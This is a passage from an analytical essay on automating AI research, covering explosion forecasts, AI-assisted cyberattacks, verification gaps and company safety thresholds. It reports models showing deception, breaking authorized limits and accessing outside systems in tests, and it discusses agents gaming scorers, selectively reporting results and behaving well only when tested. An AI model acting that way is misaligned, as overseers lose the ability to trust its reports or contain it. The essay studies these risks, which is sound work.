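where $\sigma$ measures how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows about a 370-fold increase. If plentiful work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another at all, $\sigma$ would be zero and the limits would be 2 and 10. Forecasts for a world in which people still supply the ideas therefore differ enormously, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

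In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the share of tasks that only people can do to keep shrinking fast enough, and the amount of work that AI gets from each chip to keep growing fast enough. The slower of the two sets the pace. An explosion happens in 49% of simulations, and the work done per chip is the tighter limit in 80% of them. No explosions happen in the fifth of simulations where software efficiency grows slowest, while 85% of the simulations in the fastest-growing fifth have one.

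Neither requirement is the same as fidelity or discovery, since better execution could help meet both. But if people still had to find all the new ideas, the human share would stop shrinking and the explosion could not continue.

Progress might instead come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as redesigning the network itself. If two necessary processes use equal resources and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total only halves. Some processes have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

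This pattern would be the easiest to supervise, because people would choose the methods and know what a correct result should look like. Agents could rerun published experiments or apply the same long safety test to every new model. The danger is that thorough work can make a badly chosen question look more important than it is.

Attackers also benefit from AI that executes known methods cheaply. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of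 them.

Such attacks don't need high fidelity. If an attack takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will succeed against about 11% of vulnerable targets, or 107 of every 1,000 organisations. A researcher could not use an assistant that failed nine times out of ten without detecting its failures, but an attacker can ignore them. Unreliable models can therefore do serious harm well before anyone would trust them with a long research project.

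The report is only weak evidence that models can't discover new attacks. The attackers used cheap models, and they had little reason to look for new attacks while old ones still worked.

### Discovery ahead of execution

A model that often has good ideas but makes many slips would advance some fields much faster than others. In mathematics it could try again until a proof checker accepted the result, but in a field where each test takes weeks on thousands of chips, every botched experiment would waste scarce computing time. Progress could also be sudden, because once the model finds a better algorithm, ordinary software can run it perfectly. A discovery can therefore have large effects even if the model is unreliable.

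Results are hardest to trust under this pattern, because they are unfamiliar and may contain mistakes hidden in the details. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public releases of 24 automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Code was public for 20 systems, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run were public for only nine. There were also only nine systems with any reported check that their ideas were new. They call this the verification gap.

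Nine of the systems used their results to guide further work without a person in between. In seven, the loop was mechanical. In another, the developers claimed that it was more than that but had no outside check. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, had an outside check, because it tested its predictions by physical measurement.

A second reader agreed with Ding and colleagues' judgements about novelty less often than with their judgements about released files. Missing records don't prove that results are wrong, but some errors can't be detected without them. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to a model, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 64%. If the agent reports only that one, a reviewer who reads the paper and runs the code may see nothing wrong.

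Using another model as the reviewer may not help. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a reviewer that resembles the agent can make the same mistakes at any level of ability.

The problem is especially serious in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (Leike, Schulman and Wu, 2022) argued that AI should increasingly take over this work, leaving people to review it, because evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Another argument for automating safety research is that it will otherwise fall behind, since companies are automating the research that makes models more capable.

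Some alignment questions also have good tests. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and see whether an automated method finds it. They know the answer because they planted the flaw, so they can run the test thousands of times.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes this kind of experimental work from conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. One example is an argument that a training method will stay safe in much more capable models. Researchers can test the method on the models they have, but a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. In some cases, people might learn that the argument was wrong only after relying on it.

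Persuasive errors are a particular danger here. Suppose agents produce 100 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. The reviewers then accept nine of each. If the agents get better at making flawed work look convincing, and reviewers accept 30% of it, the reviewers will accept 27 flawed proposals along with the nine sound ones. Training that rewards reviewers' approval can produce convincing errors even if the agents don't intend to mislead anyone.

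The case for giving agents much of the work in alignment research is good for experiments, because researchers can repeat them and plant flaws to test whether they are caught. The case is weaker for conceptual research, which is doubtfully easier to evaluate than to produce. Baig and colleagues found that even experienced researchers sometimes disagree about which alignment proposals are better, and models agree with researchers less often than researchers agree with each other. Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because better experimental research could help people learn how to evaluate conceptual work.

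A single discovery can be enough for misuse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that would resist attack by quantum computers. Experts had studied HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys and took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 to find. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about $10^{19}$ times easier.

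HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery prevented harm. If HAWK had been in wide use and a criminal had found the weakness first, every user would have been at risk at once, including those with excellent security. The attacks in the UK agency's report depended on careless victims, and organisations could stop most of these attacks by installing updates and using stronger logins.

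The HAWK attack took execution as well as discovery, since the model had to do a lot of exact mathematics, and it also had a researcher's help. But once a method is known, a criminal could use it without a capable model, so companies need to catch a dangerous discovery before anyone publishes or sells it. When models make known methods easy to carry out, companies can respond by watching for large numbers of suspicious requests.

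### Outside help for the weaker ability

Developers can work around a model's weaknesses without waiting for a better model. They can have a program do the arithmetic, a proof checker reject bad steps, several copies of the model vote on a move, or a person choose the research direction. The combined system may be much more capable than the model alone, so a company that tests only the model may underestimate what the system can do.

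Relying on outside help also limits how fast research can go. If people need a tenth of a project's original time to check the results, the project can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest of the work speeds up. Companies could raise that limit by checking less, and competition would encourage them to. Where a program does the checking, research could continue day and night. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that progress might then accelerate in coding, parts of mathematics and the improvement of algorithms, but not similarly in the wider economy.

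A checker makes a result trustworthy only in the respects it tests. A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, agents can exploit a scoring program, and voting among copies of a model reinforces errors that most of them share. Human reviewers can notice problems that no one thought to test for, but they get tired, have limited time, and may come to accept results from a system that has usually been right.

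Some harmful work is also easier to check than some safety work. An intruder knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded, and a codebreaker can test an attack on a weakened version of a code. Researchers have no similar test for whether a future model will remain honest. If AI's discoveries depend on outside checks, AI may find new attacks before it finds dependable ways to align more capable systems. Defenders share part of this advantage because they can use the same tests to find weaknesses first and confirm that repairs work.

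### Obeying limits and following procedures

People can also make agents safer by setting limits, for example on which files an agent may change or which computers it may contact. Whether agents respect such limits now affects which models companies release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

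OpenAI had a related problem in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. The company then tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

Staying within limits depends partly on how reliably an agent follows procedures. A small chance of overlooking a limit at each step adds up over a long task. An agent that loses track of an instruction from hours earlier fails in the same way as a model that loses its place in a long calculation, and more reliable execution would make both failures rarer.

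Deception has a different cause. A model that hides a forbidden action must have kept track of the limit well enough to identify what to hide, and it may carry out the rest of its plan correctly. Greater fidelity would then make the breach more likely to succeed. A model can also break a limit through poor judgement. Unlike a procedure that specifies every step, an instruction such as "don't touch anything outside this project" leaves the model to decide what belongs to the project.

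Tests can help distinguish these causes. If a reminder just before a risky step prevents the breach, the model had probably lost track of the limit. If breaches happen mainly when they help the model finish its task, they are probably not random slips. Attempts to hide a breach make an honest mistake even less likely. By this reasoning, the reported deception in GPT-6.1 Astra was not a failure of procedural fidelity, but its trouble staying within authorized tasks could have had any of the three causes.

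A lack of trust can slow automation even when models are technically capable, because a company that has to check all of their work can't dismiss its programmers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that stricter safety requirements are delaying its releases, although GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. One of the forecasters in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* thinks weaknesses in "epistemics and alignment" could plausibly hold back the full automation of coding.

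### What company thresholds measure

The leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for automated AI research and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. The table gives the main thresholds. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025. They may change, since eWeek reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. Google DeepMind's come from version 3 of its framework, published in September 2025 and updated in April 2026.

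| Framework | Threshold | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Overall pace |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Help with research, mostly implementation |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI research scientist better than any human, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Research ability or overall pace |
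| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress runs well above its historical rate | Overall pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The whole job |

None of these thresholds requires a separate test of fidelity or discovery. OpenAI's High level comes closest to testing execution, because it compares the model to an engineer who assists with other people's research. Its research-scientist test comes closest to testing discovery. However, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework never explains how such a scientist would differ from today's models, which already surpass people at narrow tasks.

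A threshold for the overall pace of progress works under all four patterns. It measures what a company's models, tools and staff achieve together, so it would register a speed-up even if the models alone were poor at discovery. Anthropic (2026) made this choice explicit in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which specifies that doubling the rate of progress refers to growth in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. The difference is large if computing power is the bottleneck, because researchers could then become much more productive without progress speeding up as much.

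But such thresholds give little warning. A company may recognise a change in pace only after several months of faster progress, when the feedback loop could already be well under way. Testing the abilities separately could show earlier which ability models still lacked. For example, if models already carried out long experiments reliably but chose them badly, a jump in research taste would be a warning sign even before overall progress sped up. TasteVal shows that at least part of research taste can be tested.

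Judging whether a model can do a researcher's whole job is also difficult. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models instead of relying on that judgement alone.

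The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level, and while it develops one at the Critical level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public list of safety plans when it reaches its threshold for automated research. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to work towards international agreement on when development should slow or stop, and quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the possibility of AI improving itself calls for "extreme caution".

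Companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed these lines. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyber risks and deliberate underperformance in tests, but none evaluated it for self-improvement. Outside evaluators could test taste and long exact work without a company's figures on its own progress, but they would need those figures to judge the overall pace.
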